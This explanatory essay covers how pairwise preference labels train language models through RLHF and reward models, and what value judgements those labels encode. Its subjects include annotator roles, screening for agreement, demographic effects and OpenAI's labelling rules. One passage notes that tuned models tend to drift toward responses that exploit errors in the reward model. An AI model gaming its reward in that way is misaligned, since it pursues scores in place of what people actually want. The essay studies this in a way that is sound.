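# Value judgements inside pairwise preference labels for language models

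## How a choice between two responses becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of the models' responses. Each judgement is recorded as a comparison label, which shows which of two responses to the same prompt someone considered better. Developers collect many of these labels, fit a statistical model to them, and then adjust the language model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. The people who compare the responses are called annotators (some sources say "labelers" or "crowdworkers"), though a language model can stand in for them. Annotators work for designers, who set up the labelling, write its instructions and use the results.

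The method fills a gap left by earlier training. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls the model at this stage a "document generator". Given a question, it may answer or continue with three similar questions, since documents do both. Developers would like to train the model to maximise a formula for answer quality, but nobody knows how to write one. People can still usually tell which of two answers is better.

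In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human choices to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the one that came closer to a goal the researchers had described in a sentence or two. They took three to five seconds on average to answer. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement the researchers had no obvious rule for scoring.

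### From prompt to tuned model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the idea to its language model GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's test interface, and annotators wrote the rest. Before the comparisons began, annotators also wrote example answers to some of the prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them so that the responses being compared were at least attempts at the task.

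The model then writes two or more responses to a prompt, and an annotator chooses between them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic showed crowdworkers two replies at each turn of a live conversation, which then continued from the reply they picked. OpenAI's 40 or so contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which is a faster way to collect pairs, since a ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is. Anthropic's used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, but the designers reduced the ratings to a binary signal before training, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out.

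Designers use the comparison labels to train a reward model. This is a second language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number as the score for a response to a given prompt. Training raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers the scores of rejected ones.

In the last step, tuning, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, because without it the model tends to drift towards responses that exploit errors in the reward model, which is only an approximation. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in this step and collected no human labels for them. The annotators' comparisons affected the new responses only through the reward model, which was scoring text that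 no annotator had read.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A click is a choice and a reward is a number, so designers need an assumption to connect the two. The usual one dates from 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

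The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label the reward model incurs a loss of

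−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and the training procedure adjusts the model to bring the average loss down. Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick A 73 times in 100. If the annotator does pick A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31 (with natural logarithms), and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a stronger push. The strength of the push equals the probability that the model had given to the other outcome, 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A surprising label therefore moves the scores more than an expected one.

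The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method for statisticians, conclude that comparisons can reveal only differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. OpenAI had to set the zero point by convention, and chose the average score of the answers its annotators had written. A high score therefore does not guarantee that a response is good in absolute terms. Even when both responses in a pair are wrong, the label records which one the annotator found less bad.

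To test how well reward models predict annotators' choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of annotators outside the training data, compared with 72.4% for annotators in it. Any two of OpenAI's training annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and tune the language model directly on the same labelled pairs. This method, called direct preference optimization, also relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

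### Helpful, honest and harmless

The formula does not define "better". To define it, OpenAI and Anthropic both worked in 2022 from the proposal in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) that an AI system is aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless.

A helpful assistant, on their account, clearly tries to do the task or answer the question, as concisely and efficiently as it can. It asks for details it lacks, and ideally it redirects a request that rests on a mistake, such as a plan to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information, is calibrated (claims made with 80% confidence should turn out right 80% of the time), and is candid about what it knows and can do. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory content and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts like building a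 bomb. When its advice may be very sensitive or consequential, it should act with "appropriate modesty and care".

Askell and colleagues present helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as interdependent criteria. Their definition of helpfulness includes an exception for harmful requests, and they expect the best behaviour to involve a compromise between the three. They add that what counts as harmful, and how harmful it is, varies between people and cultures. They regard honesty as the most objective criterion but consider all three at least somewhat subjective, so whoever deploys the system is responsible for the definition in use.

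Bai and colleagues measured how much two of the criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, conflict. They collected separate datasets, asking some crowdworkers to pick the more helpful reply and others, who were trying to provoke bad behaviour, to pick the more harmful one. They mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. A reward model trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other. One trained on a mixture could do well on both, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. A single score can therefore accommodate both criteria over many prompts, by determining which one prevails on each prompt.

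### Where human comparisons still enter

People made the comparisons in these early projects, but they no longer do much of this work. Designers can instead give a language model the prompt, the two responses and some written principles, and record which response it picks. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was the first documented large-scale use of such AI judges. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at $1 to $10 or more, and the price of an AI label at under one cent. Another substitute is the rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge uses to score a response. *Rubricon* (2026), for example, used rubrics to compute the rewards for training a small open model on 1,204 medical prompts. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, designers may not need a judge.

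For questions whose answers nobody can simply check, rubrics and pairwise preferences are the two dominant forms of supervision, according to *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes most model providers as still heavily dependent on RLHF and criticizes how little they disclose about it. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some comparisons now come from ordinary users, when a chatbot occasionally shows them two answers side by side, though not every company that collects these choices trains on them. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not public. The question of what a label contains applies to both kinds, because an AI judge that must pick one of two responses has the same considerations to weigh as a person.

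### A bounded task and an open question

To compare two responses, an annotator only has to click on one, but may have to decide which is better, all things considered. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists some of what a reward model has to compress into one number, including helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and whatever the framing of the comparison suggested. An annotator who considers several of these before clicking leaves the same record as one who looks only at length. Yang and colleagues make the related point that pairwise judgements, once aggregated, are harder to break down into criteria or to audit.

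Two years before the 2017 robotics paper, its first author, Paul Christiano, drew a distinction that helps show where the difficulty lies. His post *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, hosted on Arbital, describes two ends of a spectrum of what it could mean for an AI system to learn what a person wants. An ambitious learner works out someone's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to go on pursuing their goals after their death. A narrow learner picks up the person's current subgoals, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or getting a bug fixed without creating new ones.

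Christiano thought the ambitious version was very hard because it requires knowing what people want in areas where they are unsure and inconsistent, such as how to balance their own welfare against that of others. He doubted that there is always a unified "what I want" to find. The ambitious version also requires extrapolating to unfamiliar matters like population ethics, which asks how to value the existence of more or fewer people. The narrow version looked tractable to him because it avoids many of these problems. If someone's preferences are inconsistent, the system only needs to do as well as a human would. It could even learn a goal as general as keeping its user in control without settling cases where people's intuitions conflict, and it could keep asking its users as circumstances changed. Christiano acknowledged that narrow learning might fall short in the long run, when machines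 make plans no human would think of, but he expected it to go further than its critics assumed.

Comparison labels were a pure case of narrow learning when they were used to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Two people might disagree about which attempt came closer, but hardly on moral grounds. The format stayed the same when the method was applied to language, but Ouyang and colleagues note that their prompts covered a much broader range of tasks than earlier work and could include controversial and sensitive topics. Some of those prompts raise the conflicting intuitions that a narrow task was supposed to avoid.

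An annotator can judge a single case without a theory of the good, as people do every day. That is all a narrow learner needs if we consider only the label, but the argument is weaker for the reward model. The post *What is narrow value learning?* defines the narrow kind as producing the behaviour we want in some narrow domain, with no expectation that it will generalise to novel circumstances. Designers, however, build a reward model to score responses nobody has judged.

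### The sleeping-pill example

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to come off a prescribed sleeping pill without seeing a doctor. Response A gives general guidance and warns about the risks. Response B offers little guidance and urges the user to visit a doctor. Both are accurate and equally well written, so they don't differ on honesty or style. Suppose also that everyone agrees on each response's score out of ten for the other two criteria.

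| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 8 | 5 | 8 + 5k |
| Response B | 4 | 8 | 4 + 8k |

This is a conflict pair: A is better by one criterion and B by the other. To choose, an annotator needs some rate of exchange between them, and the k in the last column is that rate. The trade-off weight k is the number of points of helpfulness a person would give up for one point of harmlessness. Response A wins exactly when

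8 + 5k > 4 + 8k,

which simplifies to 4 > 3k, or k < 1.33. An annotator for whom the two criteria count equally (k = 1) values A at 13 and B at 12, and clicks on A. One who counts harmlessness double (k = 2) has 18 against 20 and clicks on B.

Nobody does this sum in their head, and real annotators would disagree about the scores too. But with the scores fixed, the choice depends only on k, so choosing a response implies a position on k even if the annotator has never thought about it. The label records that position implicitly and very coarsely. An annotator with a k of 0.2, who barely minds the risk, and one with a k of 1.3, who gives harmlessness more weight than helpfulness, both produce the label "A over B". A third annotator with a k of 1.4 produces the opposite label, despite being much closer to the second than the first is.

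The reward model learns from the label "A over B" to score responses like A above responses like B. Tuning then trains the language model to follow that ordering when it answers other people's questions about medicines and risk. If the next annotator has a k of 2, they will give the same pair the opposite label, but the reward model can still give each response only one score.

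## Choosing whose judgement the labels record

An annotator with a trade-off weight of 1 and one with a weight of 2 label the sleeping-pill pair in opposite ways, so designers affect the label when they choose whom to hire. To choose sensibly, they need to know what they want annotators for. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers seldom say this, and describes three roles annotators could have: extension, evidence and authority.

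### Three roles for an annotator

In the extension role, annotators stand in for the designers, who have views about which response is better but no time to read tens of thousands of pairs. The designers hire annotators to answer as the designers themselves would, so a label is wrong if a designer disagrees with it.

In the evidence role, annotators know something the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or what some community thinks, such as whether people there find a certain word offensive. A designer who disagrees with an annotator in a position to know has a reason to reconsider.

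In the authority role, annotators have a right to decide because of whom they represent. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give developers a reason to act, whether or not those decisions match an independent truth. He concedes that a single annotator lacks this authority, but a group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to respect their decisions. One could object that annotators answer to the designers, who pay them and can ignore them. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then defer to them.

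The roles call for different hiring, different quality checks and different ways of handling disagreement.

| Role | Whom to hire | How to check the labels | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own labels or with other annotators' labels | Treat it as noise and keep one answer |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Compare annotators with one another | Usually keep the majority answer |
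| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Neither comparison is suitable | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither comparison is suitable | Start from majority rule, then ask whether it is fair |

Suppose ten annotators see the sleeping-pill pair, and six choose A. Designers who want an extension of their own judgement can record "A over B" and treat the other four answers as errors. Designers looking for a fact can also use the majority label, because if many independent judges are each right more often than not, the majority is probably right. Designers who want to know what a community thinks need the six-to-four split, which a single label would discard. If the annotators have the authority to decide, six votes may settle the matter, but the other four can ask whether they will ever be in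 the majority.

The evidence and authority roles can be combined. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are drawn at random, an idea Coyne takes from the political philosopher David Estlund. Extension and authority are incompatible, because designers who drop everyone who disagrees with them remove the independence that representatives need. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers themselves want to match the facts or the community's opinion. In that case, they should hire people who know about those things.

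### Three ways to go wrong

Coyne calls a project self-defeating when its parts work against each other, and gives InstructGPT as one example. In its hiring tests, OpenAI favoured candidates who agreed with its researchers, but it also asked them which cultural groups' sensitivities they could recognise, which is useful only if annotators know things the researchers do not. The example is arguable, because OpenAI wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, and that aim seems to fit Coyne's own exception. The agreement test is harder to defend on those terms, because it compared candidates' sense of what is offensive with the researchers' own.

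His other example is Anthropic's 2022 project, which mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Coyne says the designers then made those judgements less independent by discussing hard cases with the crowdworkers on Slack. Bai and colleagues describe the Slack channel as a way to make sure pay was fair and to hear about problems, which weakens the charge.

Fragmentation happens when annotators can't tell which role they have. OpenAI asked its annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator may judge this by company policy, another by their own conscience, and a third by guessing what most people would say. The dataset then mixes answers to different questions, and the labels don't show which question each annotator answered. Coyne suspects that this explains some of the low agreement rates in the field, though he does not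 test the idea.

Misattribution means misrepresenting the annotators' role to the public. Coyne doesn't accuse a particular developer of it. In a hypothetical case, a company announces that a cross-section of the public decided how its chatbot discusses abortion, but it had dismissed the panellists who disagreed with its staff. If the chatbot does harm, the panel appears to share the blame, although the company kept control throughout. Coyne relates this to "agency laundering", a term from earlier work on the ethics of information technology. OpenAI avoided the problem with InstructGPT by being frank about whose preferences it used. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* states that the model is aligned to the preferences of the annotators and the researchers, and that OpenAI does not claim these are the right people to align it to.

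### Two pools from 2022

Coyne classes the InstructGPT project as extension and the Anthropic one as evidence, and the two companies did hire differently.

OpenAI found its 40 or so contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that might provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked responses by overall quality. OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with the researchers' own and aimed for 75% agreement on each. The researchers also graded candidates' written answers to delicate prompts, aiming for six out of seven. Because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to spot sensitive speech for. The researchers treated these targets as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgement.

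Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). These figures are rough because each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and more than half of the contractors may not have answered.

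Anthropic began with US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who held the site's "master" qualification. The researchers also tried its general and international workforce, but spot-checks suggested that the data was considerably worse, though they did not study this systematically. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers looked at how sophisticated and varied these people's conversations with the model were, and kept working with those who did well. They ignored agreement at this stage because they conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions would also judge responses better. Later they added workers from Upwork, with similarly light vetting.

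Bai and colleagues later found that the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on about 63% of roughly 320 pairs, and called this poor compared with results such as the 73% agreement among OpenAI's annotators. Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs, so 73% is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and 63% is about a quarter of the way.

OpenAI's rate measures agreement among annotators, however, while Anthropic's measures agreement between annotators and researchers. A rate of 63% is a bad result if crowdworkers are supposed to extend the researchers' judgement. If they are supposed to supply evidence, we can't tell from the rate alone who was right when the two groups disagreed. Anthropic's largest reward model, trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Some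 of the disagreement may therefore have come from individual mistakes that cancel out over many labels.

Ouyang and colleagues report that, for cost reasons, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons. With a single label, designers cannot distinguish a careless click from a considered difference in values, or identify which prompts people disagree about.

### What a test of agreement selects for

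Screening for agreement is meant to remove careless annotators. It removes some of them, but it also removes careful people who weigh the criteria differently from the designers. In a hypothetical hiring test with 100 pairs, 60 have one response that is better by every criterion, and the other 40 are conflict pairs.

| Candidate | Matches on 60 clear pairs | Matches on 40 conflict pairs | Total |
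|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the designers' trade-off weight | 57 | 38 | 95 |
| Careful, has a different weight | 57 | 15 | 72 |
| Careless, shares the designers' weight | 48 | 32 | 80 |

A cutoff of 75% admits the careless candidate and rejects the careful one with different values. The more conflict pairs the test contains, the more it selects candidates by their values. The agreement rate within the pool will look better after such a test, partly because the test excluded people who would have lowered it.

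For an extension project this is only partly a mistake, since the designers want annotators who weigh help against risk as they do. They would still do better to score the clear pairs and the conflict pairs separately, because under a single total an annotator who shares their values can make up for careless errors. The loss is greater for the other roles. A project that wants to know how people trade help against risk loses part of its answer if hiring screens out those who weigh the two differently from the designers.

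A cutoff of 75% is also demanding when designers themselves disagree. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The tasks differ, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but when designers are divided, it is unclear whose judgement an annotator's labels would record.

It is uncertain how much OpenAI's screening changed the labels. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test. Its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, so screening did not produce a visibly more uniform pool. The unscreened group also clearly preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's. But the comparison covered all kinds of prompts, and few of them raised questions of value. Among the prompts used to train the reward model, annotators marked 6.9% as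 sensitive and 1.1% as requests for a moral judgement. The two groups could disagree sharply about such prompts and still look similar on average.

Anthropic's method has a different bias. Choosing people for the quality of their conversations does not directly penalise unusual values, but it favours fluent and probably well-educated writers of English, who may share values. The conjecture that good writers are good judges also remained unconfirmed. Designers can test an annotator's care with checks that depend less on which response the annotator chose. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) used attention tests for a dataset called Community Alignment and had people audit the reasons annotators gave for their choices. An annotator can pass both checks and still prefer the response that the designers would have rejected.

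### What changes with an annotator's background

Whom designers hire would matter little if everyone gave much the same labels. Researchers have studied in several ways how much people's backgrounds affect their labels, with mixed results.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They talked with 21 language models about subjects they chose and scored each response from 1 to 100. They received no guidelines about what makes a response good. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each outscored the others, first across all participants and then within regions. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the US than overall. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven in Africa.

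Those are large moves in a list of 21, but chance may account for part of them. Kirk and colleagues also drew random groups of 100 people, and the order of the top ten models varied a great deal from draw to draw. Rankings also depended on the subject of the conversation. One model did well on controversial topics and badly when people could discuss anything, and another did the opposite.

Background also affected what people asked. Older participants brought up elections and travel more often than younger ones did, and people in the US asked about abortion more than people anywhere else did. After controlling for the type of conversation, 11% of the tested links between a personal trait and a topic were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. So when annotators write their own prompts, as Anthropic's did, the choice of whom to hire influences both which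 questions the reward model learns from and which answers it favours.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four responses. The researchers had written or edited three of these to differ in values. Some sets contrasted secular with traditional values, and others contrasted self-expression with economic and physical security. The World Values Survey, a long-running international study, finds that people differ mainly along these two dimensions. On these prompts, the two dimensions accounted for little of the variation between countries, while people within each country differed widely.

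Datasets like PRISM have one annotator per prompt, so a difference between two people's scores may only reflect differences in what they read. DICES, a 2023 dataset on chatbot safety, avoids this by having several people of known background rate each conversation. Kirk and colleagues cite it among the evidence that social background affects labels. Because DICES only has safety ratings, it can't show how people would weigh safety against helpfulness. Community Alignment extends the method to general preferences, with at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts.

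*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examines how annotators' demographics affected whether they labelled tweets sexist. The odds that a Black annotator called a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator, and a Latino annotator's odds were 0.46 times the White annotator's. For a tweet that a White annotator had a 20% chance of calling sexist, these ratios would imply a chance of about 58% for a Black annotator and 10% for a Latino one. Gender and age made no significant difference. But the study attributes 92% of the variance in labels to differences between tweets, and treats the effects of demographics as secondary.

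Other recent work found no difference between groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 people read short scenarios and choose between two possible actions, with ten people judging each scenario. Their willingness to choose the action that expressed a given trait was consistent across every demographic group recorded. This task is closer to comparison labelling than judging a tweet is, though the participants compared actions rather than pieces of text.

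Annotators' expertise partly determines which comparisons get labelled. OpenAI generally told its annotators to skip comparisons they lacked the knowledge to judge, although some used a translation service for simple prompts in languages they did not speak. Skipping avoids bad labels but leaves the reward model with less training data on subjects the annotators don't know well.

### When recruitment looks like demographics

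An apparent effect of annotators' background can also come from how designers recruited them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model 25 times on different portions of PRISM, and did the same with part of Community Alignment. Each labelled pair was in the training data for 20 of the runs and absent from the other five. They compared how well the model predicted each choice when it had been trained on that choice and when it had not, then looked for features that explained the gap.

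In PRISM, annotators' traits explained only a modest part of the variation in the reward model's accuracy. In Community Alignment they were the second most important group of features, mainly because the reward model did much worse on unseen choices by people who had no more than a secondary education. These people did not differ from the others in their English or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, which Zhang and colleagues had set up specifically to bring in people with less education. The gap may come from education, perhaps from class, or from something else about that round. Verhoeven and colleagues regard the recruitment as the most significant difference between the groups, but the data can't fully separate its effect from that of education.

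Designers who try to correct an unbalanced annotator pool often do so with a late, targeted round of hiring, as Zhang and colleagues did. If they change the platform, pay or training at the same time, they can easily mistake the effect of that change for a demographic difference.

### Groups and individuals

Most of the evidence suggests that a designer can't predict an annotator's labels, even roughly, from age, sex and nationality. Zhang and colleagues found wide differences within every country. Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of PRISM conversations that all began by asking whether God exists, half from religious people and half from irreligious people. Even when the question was the same, individuals' preferences still differed.

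*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) describes models tuned on feedback from separate groups, including conservative participants. Ratings varied substantially within each group, with no consensus. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) presents a method for using demographics to predict individuals' ratings. It also describes an earlier attempt in which a model beat predictions made from the text alone but gained nothing from the demographic information.

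The make-up of the pool still matters, though. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer response A in some conflict pair. Someone who knows an annotator's group can guess the annotator's choice correctly 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Two people from the same group agree 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), and two people from different groups agree 49.5% of the time, so an analyst comparing agreement rates would see almost no difference. But the majority would prefer A in a large pool from the first group and B in a large pool from the second.

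So demographics can explain individual labels poorly and still affect what a reward model learns. The effect should be largest on pairs where opinion is nearly even, which are likely to include conflict pairs. Where nine in ten people in every group prefer the same response, it matters little which annotators designers hire, as long as they pay attention.

The same arithmetic shows the risk of treating one annotator's choice as the group's preference. An annotator from the second group in the example has a 45% chance of choosing A, so that person's label is very weak evidence of what the group prefers. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that recorded choices are better evidence of what people want than descriptions of who they are, because choices can also show that two groups barely differ.

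### What a representative sample repairs

Kirk and colleagues directly tested what happens when some people choose a model on behalf of others. They drew small groups from their US and UK samples, which they had matched to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Each group picked the language model it had rated highest on average. They then checked how well that choice suited everyone else.

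Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. The groups had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members, a range that includes OpenAI's 40 contractors and the 20 or so people who produced most of Anthropic's data. The comparison is loose because those annotators each labelled far more pairs than a PRISM participant did. The extra labels give a clearer picture of each annotator's preferences, but they don't make those preferences more typical.

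Restricting the group by background usually hurt the people left out. In the US sample, 100 men made worse choices for the population than 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to choose slightly better for the US population than representative groups did, but worse for people who were not white. A designer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) presents a method for testing models on representative samples for the same reason, that a single overall score can hide disagreement between populations.

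A representative sample protects against systematic differences between the people who choose a model and the people who have to live with the choice, but it doesn't make those people agree. Even the most popular model in the US sample was the top choice of only 45% of participants who saw it alongside others, so whichever model the group chose, most people would have preferred a different one.

Annotators can also choose only from the responses they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues gave their survey prompts to 21 language models, the English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed. Designers usually produce the responses for a comparison by running a model several times. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of four such responses leaned towards traditional values or towards security. Suppose a user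 writes about a bereavement, and some annotators would like a reply that draws on the user's faith. If both responses are secular, those annotators have to choose on some other ground, and their labels do not record that preference.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". When they did so, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%. They then used PRISM's prompts to try to train models towards each of the four values. Models tuned on ordinary responses beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, while those tuned on the varied responses won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge both picked the preferred responses and scored the results, so the experiment shows what a reward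 signal can learn from varied pairs but not how human annotators would have chosen. Whoever judges, a comparison between two secular replies holds no information about a religious one.

Whether a sample is representative also depends on which traits its designers match. PRISM's census samples match age, sex and ethnicity in two countries, but its full set of participants was still disproportionately white, Western and educated. All of them spoke English and had signed up to a website for paid studies. If people who share the matched traits vary as widely as these studies suggest, matching does not guarantee a typical spread of trade-off weights. A true random draw from the population would do better, because nobody has to know in advance which traits matter, but it is much harder to carry out.

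Researchers also choose which population the labels should represent. InstructGPT's prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, whom OpenAI admitted from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues list other people with a stake in the result, including the users of customers' products and members of the public who never use the model. A sample that accurately represents one of these groups can misrepresent the others.

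### Different annotators for different questions

Coyne doubts that one pool of annotators could serve every purpose. He recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own annotators, instructions, checks and rule for combining answers.

Coyne favours extension for questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because no fact settles them and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. He favours evidence for the accuracy of a medical dose, where it should come from people who know, and for offensive words in song lyrics, where it should show what the community thinks. He favours authority for politically contested matters, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. That election had a factual winner, but he argues that refusing to answer raises a question of democratic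 legitimacy, on which the public should have a say.

These assignments are open to argument, because the designers judge whether a question is "fact" or "contested", and some people will reject that judgement. Coyne also sees a drawback in moving away from extension, because a company that defers to annotators can disown the results, while one that uses them to extend its own views stays plainly responsible. Separate pipelines also cost more, and he accepts that at some point adding another would not be worth it.

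Designers who replace people with an AI judge must still choose its role. As Coyne reads Constitutional AI, designers extend their own judgement by writing the principles, and the model then applies them using what it learned from its training text, which may reflect community standards, independent moral reasoning or a mixture. Replacing people with a model can also change the labels. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* cites 2024 research in which people were less sensitive to errors and favoured responses that shared their stance, while advanced models put more emphasis on correctness and harmlessness. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to be representative writes the principles, so the model extends the public's judgement instead of the company's.

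Separate pipelines would not settle the sleeping-pill pair. Even if one ideal panel scored the two responses for helpfulness and another scored them for harmlessness, the designers would still need a value for k to weight the scores. Coyne acknowledges that any single score involves such a weighting. He says designers can set it themselves, look for evidence about it, or let representatives decide, the same options they considered for everything else, but he doesn't say which they should choose.

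## Writing the instructions

Designers can use the labelling instructions, the written guidance on what counts as a better response, to tell annotators whether to prioritise being helpful or avoiding harm. Companies rarely publish these documents, but OpenAI printed excerpts from two of them in an appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The main excerpt takes up about a page. Every clause in it settles part of the comparison but leaves the annotator some discretion over which response is better.

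### OpenAI's rules, clause by clause

OpenAI wrote these rules for the final evaluations of InstructGPT, in which annotators judged the output of finished models. The rules begin with definitions of "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless".

Under the instructions, a helpful output follows the user's intention and helps with the task. Many of the examples concern craft, such as writing clearly and not rambling. Others are small value judgements, such as not assuming that "football" means American football or that "the president" means the US president. Annotators should also favour an output that answers the question the user meant to ask, so they have to guess what a stranger wanted, usually without knowing where the prompt came from.

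A truthful output is accurate and doesn't mislead. OpenAI chose "truthful" over "honest" because honesty depends on what a model believes, which nobody could measure. The guidance on truthfulness is fairly definite. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject the premise rather than answer "It's not totally clear."

A harmless output causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment, or the institutions and resources that human wellbeing depends on. Annotators need moral and political views to apply much of this definition, because they have to decide what social harm is, which institutions are necessary, and when language is biased against a group. The definition also overlaps with those of truthfulness and helpfulness. Bad real-world advice counts as harmful, but it may also be untrue. Sexual or violent content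 counts as harmful only if the user didn't ask for it, so harmlessness depends partly on what the user wants, which is also the core of helpfulness.

Under the rules for trade-offs, truth and harmlessness outrank helpfulness for most tasks. An annotator should still prefer the more helpful output if it is "much more helpful" and "only slightly less truthful / harmless", and the task is outside any "high stakes domain", such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

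When two outputs are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, OpenAI tells annotators to rank lower the one more likely to harm the end user, meaning the people the task affects most in the real world. Read literally, this rule favours a comforting falsehood over a hurtful truth. It also has annotators weigh how likely a harm is, but not how bad it would be. If the task doesn't make clear which output is more likely to cause harm, the annotator marks a tie.

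For borderline cases, annotators imagine that a customer assistant is helping them with the task and choose the output they would rather receive. This gives them a point of view but no standard for judging the outputs, so cautious people may prefer cautious answers. It also leaves out anyone who isn't the customer, such as the neighbour in a cruel joke that the customer might be happy to receive. The trade-off rules end with a note that these choices can be hard and a request that annotators use their best judgement.

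| Clause | What it settles | What the annotator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Which qualities count | What the user meant, and what counts as social harm, bias or bad advice |
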